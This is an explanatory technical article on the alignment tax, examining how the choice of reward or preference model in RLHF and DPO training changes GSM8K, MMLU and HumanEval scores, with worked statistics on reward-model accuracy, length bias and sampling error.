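# Alignment tax on reasoning and coding benchmarks: how the choice of preference model changes GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval scores

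## What the alignment tax is and how it is measured

The alignment tax is the accuracy that a language model loses on standard tests when its developers train it to give answers people prefer. This training turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. It uses too many answers for people to read them all, so a second model, the preference model, scores or compares them, and the training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Preference models usually learn from human judgements about which of two answers is better, and a person may favour the clearer of two solutions to an arithmetic problem without checking the sum. Whether the language model gets better or worse at arithmetic therefore depends partly on the choice of preference model. How much that choice matters remains an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on which scores one compares.

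### How preference training works

The process starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. For InstructGPT, an early and much-copied example, OpenAI started from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers and saved the result as the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint, a checkpoint being a saved state of a model.

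Models then answered further prompts, and the contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. Ouyang and colleagues used these pairs to train a reward model, a preference model that gives a numerical score to one answer at a time. They removed the final layer of an SFT model and trained the model to output a number instead of words.

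The link between scores and human choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero.

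This formula doesn't account for correctness, so a wrong solution that the contractors preferred counts as a win. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they hadn't been trained on with 69.6% accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues also generally told contractors to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, which probably left few examples of hard mathematics and code in the data.

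Other preference models do not score each answer separately. A pairwise preference model reads two answers together and outputs the probability that the first is better. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

The last stage updates the language model itself, which at this point goes by the name of policy. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the update raises the probability of answers that scored well. With nothing to hold it back, the policy can drift towards text that the reward model scores highly and people do not like. The usual objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty:

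$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference checkpoint $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT checkpoint, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017), optimizes the objective by sampling answers from the current policy, scoring them, and shifting probability towards the better ones, while a clipping rule discourages large steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023), trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer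 relative to the rejected one. A preference model can still affect the result under DPO, because developers often use one to choose the preferred answer in each pair.

The objective has an exact solution, set out in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), and the solution makes it easy to see where a tax can come from:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

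The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the reference checkpoint solves a problem 60% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, and set $\beta$ to 0.5. A reward model that scores the right answer half a point higher raises accuracy to 80%, while one that scores the wrong answer half a point higher cuts it to 36%. With $\beta$ at 5, the same two reward models produce 62% and 58%, because the stronger penalty keeps the policy close to the reference checkpoint. Real training only approximates the optimum, and over a whole benchmark a reward model will err on some problems and not on others. Still, the example suggests checking how often the preference model ranks right answers above wrong ones, and how far training lets the policy shift toward the answers that model scores higher.

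### Score before, minus score after

For a given benchmark,

$$\text{tax} = \text{score of the starting checkpoint} - \text{score after preference training}.$$

The tax is positive when the score falls and negative when it rises. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use the same subtraction with the pretrained model as the starting point. Some researchers set every gain to zero, which makes preference models harder to compare, because two of them could both show a tax of zero even if one had raised the score by ten points.

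The choice of starting checkpoint matters more than it may seem. Take four models with invented scores on one mathematics benchmark:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 50% |
| SFT checkpoint | 58% |
| Policy trained with reward model A | 52% |
| Policy trained with reward model B | 55% |

Policy B has a tax of −5 points relative to the pretrained model, which is a gain, and a tax of 3 points relative to the SFT checkpoint, which is a loss. It also scores 3 points higher than policy A, but this difference is the effect of swapping one reward model for another, not a before-and-after comparison. Someone could use this table to claim either that reward model B "improves mathematics" or that it "damages mathematics".

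The gap between A and B does not depend on the baseline. The two taxes are 6 and 3 points against the SFT checkpoint and −2 and −5 points against the pretrained model, so the gap is 3 points in both cases. This gap measures the effect of the reward model only if both policies started from the same checkpoint and the developers changed nothing else.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also reduce its accuracy. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this loss the safety tax when it affects reasoning. The refusal data and the safety objective cause the loss, so it can occur even when a preference model ranks every mathematical solution correctly.

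### The benchmarks

GSM8K is one of four benchmarks that recur in studies of preference training. It is a collection of grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) commissioned from human writers for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, with about 7,500 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Only the final answer counts, so a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning is marked correct. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to give the answer without the steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Preference training that changes how fully a model writes out its work could therefore change its GSM8K score without changing its ability to do arithmetic.

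MMLU tests knowledge across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gathered 14,079 test questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25%. Their evaluation compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest, so the model does not have to write an answer. The evaluation in *LangProBe* (2025), a benchmark for programs built out of language-model calls, matches the model's predicted option against the correct one as text. A policy that has learned to open with an explanation might lose points under one procedure but not the other.

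HumanEval consists of 164 Python problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote them by hand because their training data, taken from the code-hosting site GitHub, already contained solutions to many published problems. The model receives a function's name, its inputs and a short description, and has to supply the code. A program counts as correct if it passes the problem's unit tests, 7.7 of them on average. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes. To estimate it for a problem, Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n of programs, count the c that pass, and compute

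$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which for k = 1 is just the fraction that pass. They then average over the problems.

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is similar but larger. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, collected 974 short Python tasks from crowdworkers, with three test cases each, and set aside 500 as the test set. After they checked and edited 100 tasks to remove ambiguities, the same model's success rate on those tasks rose from 63% to 79%, a bigger change than most of the differences attributed to preference training on such tests. A single problem is worth 0.6 percentage points on HumanEval and less than 0.1 on GSM8K, so sampling error affects the code results more.

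All of these tests were hard when they appeared. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, against an estimated 89.8% for human experts, and OpenAI's code model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. The leading models now score so close to the ceiling on all four benchmarks that the scores no longer distinguish them. Scores near the ceiling can still fall but have little room to rise, so researchers still use the tests mainly to compare training methods on smaller models. Sun, Zhang and colleagues, for example, include MMLU among their tests of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Scores at that size can still move in both directions, and a training run takes little enough compute to repeat with a different preference model.

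### Early measurements

The first measurements date from 2021 and 2022. They concern models of the GPT-3 generation, which were far weaker for their size than current models, so the parameter counts below do not carry over to current ones.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used "alignment tax" for the worry that aligned models might perform worse than raw ones. They tested this by adding a prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each problem, without any preference training, and comparing scores with and without the prompt. On HumanEval, the prompt lowered the scores of smaller models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at all sizes, but the formatting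 of the questions changed scores much more than the prompt did.

Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO caused a tax on public benchmarks. The table gives the scores of their largest models (175 billion parameters) when the prompt contained a few worked examples. DROP requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, SQuADv2 and QuAC test reading comprehension, HellaSwag tests common sense, and the last row tests translation.

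| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Plain PPO scored below GPT-3 in every row, by almost 18 points on SQuADv2. For the results in the last column, Ouyang and colleagues added a second term to the objective, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(x)]$ over samples of pretraining text, which rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. This removed most of the drop in scores, and the contractors liked the answers about as much as before. In experiments on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, raising the KL penalty instead, even to 100 times its default value, did not restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and it lowered the reward considerably.

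In these real numbers, as in the invented ones, the sign of the tax depends on the baseline. On translation, the final model has a tax of about 3 points against GPT-3 and a gain of 1.7 against the SFT model. On QuAC, it has a gain of 1.6 against GPT-3 and a tax of 1.8 against the SFT model. The stage at which the damage occurs also depends on the prompt. With worked examples, SFT does not lower the DROP score, and PPO lowers it by 8 points. Without them, SFT lowers the score from 27.5 to 15.8, before any reward model is used, and PPO lowers it by only another 2.7.

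None of these results can be attributed to the reward model, because Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of a single size, 6 billion parameters. They also started PPO from separately trained SFT models, so the SFT column is not quite the "before" score that the definition requires.

A month later, Anthropic reported a more encouraging result. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with PPO and no SFT stage, and compared them with the raw pretrained models. Averaged over MMLU and several other tests, the small models lost accuracy, a drop Bai and colleagues describe as severe. The models of 13 and 52 billion parameters gained when the prompt had no worked examples and stayed level when it had some. HumanEval showed the same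 split between small and large models among those first fine-tuned on Python, although the human feedback contained almost no code. Bai and colleagues call the gains modest, and on HumanEval they got a slightly larger gain from the code model without RLHF by adding a couple of code examples to its prompt.

The small models' losses may be related to the reward model. Almost all of the comparison data came from 52-billion-parameter models, and Bai and colleagues raise the possibility that small policies therefore produced answers unlike those the reward model had learned to score. They also trained one series of policies against a 52-billion-parameter reward model and another against reward models the same size as each policy. The small reward models eventually led to worse policies, but the researchers measured this with the score from another large reward model, trained on a separate half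 of the data, rather than with accuracy on MMLU or HumanEval.

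## RLHF Workflow (2024): two reward models in one training pipeline

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used two reward models in the same training pipeline and compared the resulting policies' accuracy on GSM8K, MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with a reward model. The policy trained with the weaker reward model scored lower on three of the four tests and equal on the fourth, and Dong and colleagues named that reward model's poor reasoning as one important reason. The gaps are small, and the comparison is a single table row in a paper written mainly to publish a reproducible training recipe.

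### The pipeline

Dong and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter pretrained model from 2024. They fine-tuned it on public collections of example answers, several of them mathematics or code. The resulting SFT checkpoint solved 74.2% of GSM8K problems before any preference training.

Preference training then ran for three rounds, with 20,000 new prompts in each. The current policy wrote eight or sixteen answers to every prompt (the paper gives both numbers) and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, the lowest-scoring answer became the rejected one, and DPO trained the policy on the pairs collected so far. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(m)$, where

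$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

The margin $m$ starts at zero, when the policy is still the SFT checkpoint $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and grows as the policy raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The coefficient $\beta$ is the same as in the KL penalty and is set to 0.1 here.

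Collecting new pairs in every round keeps the training data close to the policy's current answers. An older dataset may not cover those answers, because a policy can change a lot during training. Dong and colleagues point out that in Bai and colleagues' PPO runs, the average ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model exceeded $e^{25}$.

In these rounds, the reward model's scores alone determine which answers to reward in up to 60,000 pairs. No person labels the answers and no program checks them, so swapping the reward model changes the entire training signal.

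### The two reward models

Dong and colleagues built their own reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same base model. They released it as FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 (FsfairX below). They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on about 850,000 pairs from ten public datasets. About a quarter of the pairs come from datasets for reasoning, mathematics or code. The largest of these datasets, UltraInteract, pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones.

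The alternative was UltraRM-13B, which other researchers released in 2023. It has more parameters but an older base model, Llama-2-13B. It was trained on UltraFeedback, a large set of answers rated by GPT-4, and on human preferences about chatbot answers, Reddit comments and summaries. None of these datasets focuses on reasoning.

Dong and colleagues tested both reward models on *RewardBench* (2024), which measures how often a preference model picks the better of two answers. Its reasoning questions pair correct code with a buggy version, and reference solutions to mathematics problems with a model's wrong solutions. Random guessing scores 50%.

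| Preference model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | 96.4 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 62.4 |
| FsfairX | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Pairwise preference model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

The last row is a pairwise preference model that Dong and colleagues trained on the same data as FsfairX. It outputs the letter A or B, and the relative probability of the two letters gives the chance that answer A is better. The researchers shuffled the answers during training so the model would not learn to favour a position.

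Although this model was the best of the three at reasoning, Dong and colleagues did not use it to train a policy. It reads two answers at a time, so ranking many answers takes more work. They also wanted to subtract a length penalty, which is easier with a numerical score. Outside reasoning, FsfairX did about as well.

### The scores

The table gives accuracy in percent. GSM8K prompts contained eight worked examples and MMLU prompts five, while the code tests had none.

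| Policy | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 74.2 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 62.3 |
| Trained with FsfairX | 80.7 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 60.8 |
| Trained with FsfairX and a length penalty | 78.8 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 62.4 |
| Trained with UltraRM-13B | 78.9 | 64.9 | 63.7 | 60.8 |

Compared with the SFT checkpoint, the model trained with FsfairX scored 6.5 points higher on GSM8K and 0.6 higher on MMLU, but 0.6 lower on HumanEval and 1.5 lower on MBPP. The model trained with UltraRM-13B scored 4.7 points higher on GSM8K and 0.2 higher on MMLU, but 1.5 lower on both HumanEval and MBPP. Using UltraRM-13B instead of FsfairX therefore lowered the score by 1.8 points on GSM8K, 0.4 on MMLU and 0.9 on HumanEval, and made no difference on MBPP.

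On GSM8K and MMLU, scores rose from the SFT checkpoint with both reward models, but less with the weaker one, UltraRM-13B. Dong and colleagues write that accuracy "drops more" with UltraRM-13B, which does not fit these two tests. Only the code tests show an alignment tax, and there the choice of reward model made a difference of less than one point.

### The explanation from weak reasoning and style

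Dong and colleagues suggest that UltraRM-13B may give poor signals in conversations that involve reasoning, because it often cannot tell a right solution from a wrong one, and that it may score code with many comments too highly. Comments cannot make a program fail a unit test, so the second flaw would lower HumanEval scores only if the model scored heavily commented code with a bug above plainer code without one, or if learning to write comments made the code worse.

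RLHF Workflow directly measures one preference for style, the preference for longer answers. It samples several answers to each of 2,000 prompts from the SFT checkpoint and computes the correlation between an answer's length and its score. The average correlation is 0.19 for UltraRM-13B and 0.06 for FsfairX. Both are weak, but training on the best and worst answers exaggerates them. If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the best of eight answers scores about 2.85 standard deviations higher than the worst. It would then be longer by about 0.54 standard deviations under UltraRM-13B and 0.17 under FsfairX, and three rounds of training can add to the effect.

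The training data may explain the difference. Both reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, where the preferred answers average 280 tokens (words or word fragments) and the rejected ones 211. FsfairX was also trained on three datasets where the preferred answers are shorter than the rejected ones, including UltraInteract. Consistent with this, the policy trained with UltraRM-13B wrote answers about 14% longer than the policy trained with FsfairX on 500 chat prompts.

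The training loss also fell lower with UltraRM-13B. Dong and colleagues took this to mean that its labels were more consistent and easier to learn. A simple rule such as favouring longer answers would have this effect, but so would many other rules.

### How wrong labels could lower accuracy

To estimate how much a reward model's reasoning could matter, suppose the policy has a 75% chance of solving each mathematics problem, close to the SFT checkpoint's rate on GSM8K. Two of its answers, chosen at random, would both be right 56% of the time (0.75²). One would be right and the other wrong 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), and both would be wrong the remaining 6%.

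Only mixed pairs, with one right and one wrong answer, can train the policy to prefer right final answers. When both answers reach the right number, the label has to reflect something else, such as length, layout or the clarity of the steps. Most labels would therefore train the policy on style even if the reward model never made a mistake. Real problems also vary in difficulty, which further lowers the share of mixed pairs. If a policy always solved three quarters of the problems and never solved the rest, there would be no mixed pairs.

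On the mixed pairs, a wrong label works against a right one. The gradient of the DPO loss on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is one half for every pair at the start of training. A wrong label thus pushes the policy about as hard as a right label on a similar pair, in the opposite direction. Subtracting wrong labels from right ones gives a rough measure of the useful signal:

| Preference model | Right labels per 100 mixed pairs | Wrong labels | Net |
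|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | 62.4 | 37.6 | 25 |
| FsfairX | 86.4 | 13.6 | 73 |
| Pairwise preference model | 94.7 | 5.3 | 89 |

By this measure, FsfairX gives almost three times as much useful signal as UltraRM-13B. The actual pipeline pairs the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers instead of drawing pairs at random, which should widen the gap. If a reward model's scores were unrelated to correctness, this would amount to choosing a random pair, which would contain one right and one wrong answer 37.5% of the time, with the wrong answer preferred in half of those cases. A perfect reward model would pair a right answer with a wrong one whenever the sample contained both, which happens 90% of the time with eight independent answers to the same problem.

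Later training methods for mathematics can use a verifier instead of a preference model to choose the pairs. In the iterative DPO baseline of *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a verifier scores 8 or 16 solutions, and each pair combines the highest-scoring solution with a randomly chosen failing one, so every pair contains a right and a wrong solution.

A low net signal still does not amount to a tax. Suppose every mixed pair gets the right label with probability $a$, whatever the problem. The expected DPO loss is then smallest when $\sigma(m)=a$, and at that point training has multiplied the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by

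$$\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For $a = 0.624$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 158, enough to raise accuracy from 75% to 99.8%. No real run comes close, since training stops early and what a policy learns on one problem carries over only partly to the next, but the direction of the change is still informative. Random errors slow the improvement but do not reverse it as long as the reward model is right more than half the time. A reward model can lower accuracy through its labels on mixed pairs only if it is wrong more often than right on some recognizable kind of problem or answer.

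GSM8K accuracy rose with both reward models, but less with UltraRM-13B. This is consistent with the explanation above, but also with others.

### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

The net figures of 25, 73 and 89 are based on the assumption that a preference model is as accurate on the policy's own answers as on *RewardBench*. It may be less accurate during training, because it has to compare several solutions by the same policy, which probably look much alike. In the mathematics part of *RewardBench*, the right solution is a reference answer and the wrong one comes from a model, so a difference in style may help the preference model pick the right one.

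*RM-Bench* (2024) tested FsfairX on pairs closer to the training situation. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate solutions to problems from MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K, and kept one right and one wrong solution per problem. It then produced each solution in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting.

When both solutions had the same style, FsfairX picked the right one 65.3% of the time, far below its 86.4% on *RewardBench*. At that rate, right labels outnumber wrong ones by 31 per 100, down from 73. Accuracy was 82.7% when the right solution had the more elaborate style and 41.8% when the wrong solution had it. The second figure is below chance, so wrong labels would outnumber right ones by 16 per 100 on such pairs. This kind of systematic error could lower a policy's accuracy, and it occurs in the supposedly better of the two reward models.

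*RM-Bench* does not list UltraRM-13B, so it doesn't show whether UltraRM-13B would do worse than FsfairX on these pairs. UltraRM-13B's score on the original test, the reasoning part of *RewardBench*, is also uncertain. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) reports 73.8%, 11 points more than Dong and colleagues. That figure raises the net signal from 25 to 48. The two reward models stay in the same order, but the gap between them, which is meant to explain the benchmark scores, shrinks by about half.

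### The gaps beside sampling error

A benchmark is a finite sample of questions, and another sample of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. On the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, it is about 1.1 points for each of the two trained policies. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

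$$\sqrt{\frac{0.807\times0.193}{1319}+\frac{0.789\times0.211}{1319}} \approx 0.0156,$$

or 1.6 points. The gap of 1.8 points between the two reward models is about 24 questions, or 1.2 standard errors. A gap at least this large would turn up about a quarter of the time between two policies of equal ability.

This calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both policies answered the same questions and probably failed on many of the same ones. The standard error of the gap depends on how often exactly one of them was right. If that happened on 10% of the questions, the standard error would be 0.9 points and the gap would be about two standard errors. At 20%, the standard error would be 1.2 points and the gap would be 1.5 standard errors. The published totals do not show how often it happened. None of these figures includes the variation between training runs, and measuring that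 would require repeating the training with each reward model.

The other gaps are weaker evidence. On HumanEval the difference is one or two problems out of 164, and its standard error is more than 5 points. The policy trained with FsfairX solved 106 problems, and the other policy's score of 63.7% falls between 104 problems (63.4%) and 105 (64.0%). The MMLU gap of 0.4 points is about 0.7 standard errors, and there is no gap on MBPP. The alignment taxes on code, measured against the SFT checkpoint, are also within the noise.

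The GSM8K improvement over the SFT checkpoint is much clearer, at about four standard errors for FsfairX and almost three for UltraRM-13B. The data therefore support the conclusion that this kind of preference training raised GSM8K accuracy, but they provide little evidence that the choice between these two reward models changed it.

### What else moved the scores

The experiment with the length penalty gives a useful comparison, because it keeps FsfairX and changes only how the pipeline uses its scores. Dong and colleagues replaced the score $r(x,y)$ with

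$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of characters in the answer and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The resulting policy wrote chat answers that were about 42% shorter. Its GSM8K score was 1.9 points lower than without the penalty, practically the same difference as the swap to UltraRM-13B made. On HumanEval and MBPP it scored 1.9 and 1.6 points higher.

Length may matter in opposite ways on the two kinds of test. A penalty on characters may discourage a policy from writing out its arithmetic, while code can lose explanation and comments without lowering the score. But all these differences are about as small as the ones between the reward models, so they may be noise too. Either way, they make it hard to attribute a 1.8-point gap to reasoning ability when the reward models also differ in length bias. If anything, the GSM8K result suggests that a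 bias toward longer answers might help on that test. UltraRM-13B's weaker reasoning would then have had to outweigh that advantage.

Dong and colleagues also trained the SFT checkpoint with ordinary DPO on Nectar, an existing dataset of answers with AI feedback, without using either reward model. That policy scored 79.8% on GSM8K, between the two policies trained in rounds, so most of the improvement appears without FsfairX's labels. They attribute the gains to abilities the model already had from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which DPO helps it use. They argue that 60,000 prompts are too few, compared with the data of the earlier stages, to have taught much new mathematics.

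The swap also changed several things at once. FsfairX has a newer base model, far more reasoning data in its training set, a weaker length bias, and a safety score 33 points higher. Isolating the effect of the reasoning data would require two reward models with the same base model and similar length bias, only one of them trained on the reasoning pairs.

The choice of reward model had a much larger effect on chat quality. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a policy's answers with reference answers, and one version of its score corrects for length. On that version, the policy trained with FsfairX won 37.2% of comparisons and the policy trained with UltraRM-13B won 20.7%. The FsfairX policy won 31.3% when the judge was set up differently, which is still more than 10 points above the UltraRM-13B policy.

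Chat scores can also rise while benchmark accuracy falls. Dong and colleagues mention a variant of their policy that reached 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and also did better on a second chat test, but its performance on the academic benchmarks "drops significantly". They chose to present a different policy after people had looked at its answers to random prompts. The remark omits the variant's benchmark scores and the change that produced them. If the variant used FsfairX, then benchmark scores can rise or fall with the same reward model, depending on how one trains against it. Because the main policy was chosen from several, comparing it with a policy from a single UltraRM-13B run could also favor it.

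Kim and Seo found evidence against the weak-reasoning explanation. They used PPO to train one policy against UltraRM-13B and another against Starling-RM-34B, a larger reward model that scored 90.6% on the reasoning part of *RewardBench*. They tested both on Super-NaturalInstructions, a set of language tasks scored by how closely the output matches a reference answer. The SFT checkpoint scored 34.9, the policy trained with UltraRM-13B scored 28.8, and the one trained with Starling-RM-34B scored 17.3. The tax was therefore almost three times as large with the reward model that was better at reasoning.

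This test has little to do with GSM8K, and extra words lower the score. When Kim and Seo rewarded length alone, the score fell to 7.4. They also wrote a formula that rewarded length on open-ended questions and similarity to a reference answer on the rest. It caused no alignment tax, although it picked the better answer on only 57% of the reasoning pairs. For tasks that call for a short, fixed answer, the style a reward model encourages seems to matter more than its ability to judge reasoning.

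### INPO: the same checkpoint with a pairwise preference model

If better reasoning in the preference model helps, the pairwise model with 94.7% accuracy should give better results than FsfairX. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the pairwise model to train the same SFT checkpoint in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, mainly to test a new training method, INPO.

The method does without the Bradley–Terry formula. Numerical scores imply that if answer A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C, and human preferences do not always follow that rule. INPO works with win probabilities and treats training as a game between two policies, each of which tries to write answers that beat the other's. A KL penalty ties both to the SFT checkpoint. At the equilibrium of this game, known as the Nash policy, a policy wins at least half the time against any other, leaving the penalty aside. The policy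 approaches the equilibrium by playing against itself, and each step aims for

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\tau/\eta}\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\tau/\eta}\;\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi_t)/\eta\big).$$

Here $P(y\succ\pi_t)$ is the probability that answer $y$ beats an answer from the current policy, $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and a larger $\eta$ means a smaller step. The formula resembles the optimal policy for a reward model, but uses a win probability instead of a reward score. Zhang and colleagues set $\tau$ to a third of $\eta$, so each step keeps the policy close to both its previous version and the SFT checkpoint. Like DPO, the method only needs data on which answer in each pair won.

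The pipeline otherwise followed Dong and colleagues, with three rounds and eight answers per prompt. Because the preference model compares two answers at a time, Zhang and colleagues used a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons to find the best and worst answers. They compared INPO with iterative DPO and with SPPO, another method based on self-play.

| Policy | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 73.4 | 62.4 |
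| Iterative DPO | 81.3 | 63.1 |
| SPPO | 80.9 | 63.1 |
| INPO | 80.8 | 63.1 |

All three training methods raised GSM8K scores by more than 7 points and MMLU scores by less than 1, with hardly any difference between the methods.

Every trained policy in the table used the pairwise model, so these results do not show whether it did better than FsfairX. Zhang and colleagues also ran iterative DPO and INPO with FsfairX, but they compared the two preference models only on chat tests. Replacing FsfairX with the pairwise model raised iterative DPO's win rate from 28.3% to 28.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 24.2% to 29.6% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems. INPO's win rate rose from 37.6% to 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 34.7% to 37.8% on Arena-Hard.

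One could compare across the papers instead. Iterative DPO raised GSM8K by 7.9 points with the pairwise model and by 6.5 with FsfairX. The 1.4-point difference is in the expected direction, but it is only about 0.6 standard errors, and the papers did not measure in the same way. The same SFT checkpoint scored 74.2% on GSM8K and 64.7% on MMLU for Dong and colleagues, but 73.4% and 62.4% for Zhang and colleagues. The 2.3-point gap between their MMLU scores for this checkpoint is larger than any change in MMLU that either group found after training. Comparing gains instead of final scores removes part of the problem, though a different prompt format could affect a checkpoint and the policy trained from it by different amounts.

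Zhang and colleagues also repeated the training from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already put through preference training. Iterative DPO then lowered GSM8K from 76.4% to 74.2%, and SPPO lowered it to 74.8%, while INPO left it at 76.8%. The 2.2-point tax under iterative DPO is only 1.3 standard errors, so it may not be real. By contrast, from the SFT checkpoint, iterative DPO had raised the score by 7.9 points. On this evidence, the starting checkpoint made a difference of about 10 points, which is more than four standard errors and several times the 1.8 points between FsfairX and UltraRM-13B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier preference training leaves less room for improvement.

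A later experiment with other models is consistent with this. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for adjusting how strongly a reward signal affects a model. The same increase in strength, from zero to 2, lowered GSM8K by 2.3 points for a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B (57.0% to 54.7%) and by 16.7 points for one based on Qwen2.5-7B (82.2% to 65.5%).

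## Unpacking DPO and PPO (2024): larger reward models and broader training data

Dong and colleagues' two reward models differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied size and training data separately. They trained the same policy separately with each of four reward models, which had 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained on narrow or broad preference data. The larger reward models raised GSM8K scores and changed little else. The broader data included mathematics but lowered GSM8K scores, even where it greatly raised the reward model's RewardBench score. Neither effect can be clearly distinguished from noise, because the GSM8K scores appear to be based on only 200 questions.

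### Four reward models and one policy

The policy was Tülu 2 13B, an SFT checkpoint that the Allen Institute for AI had made from Meta's Llama 2. The four reward models started from the 13B and 70B versions of Tülu 2. Two were trained only on a 60,908-pair version of UltraFeedback. The other two were trained on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs, which combined the UltraFeedback pairs with equally large samples of Nectar, Anthropic's human comparisons (HH-RLHF) and votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, plus two smaller datasets. One of these, PRM800k, pairs a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one and supplied 6,949 pairs, less than 3% of the mixture.

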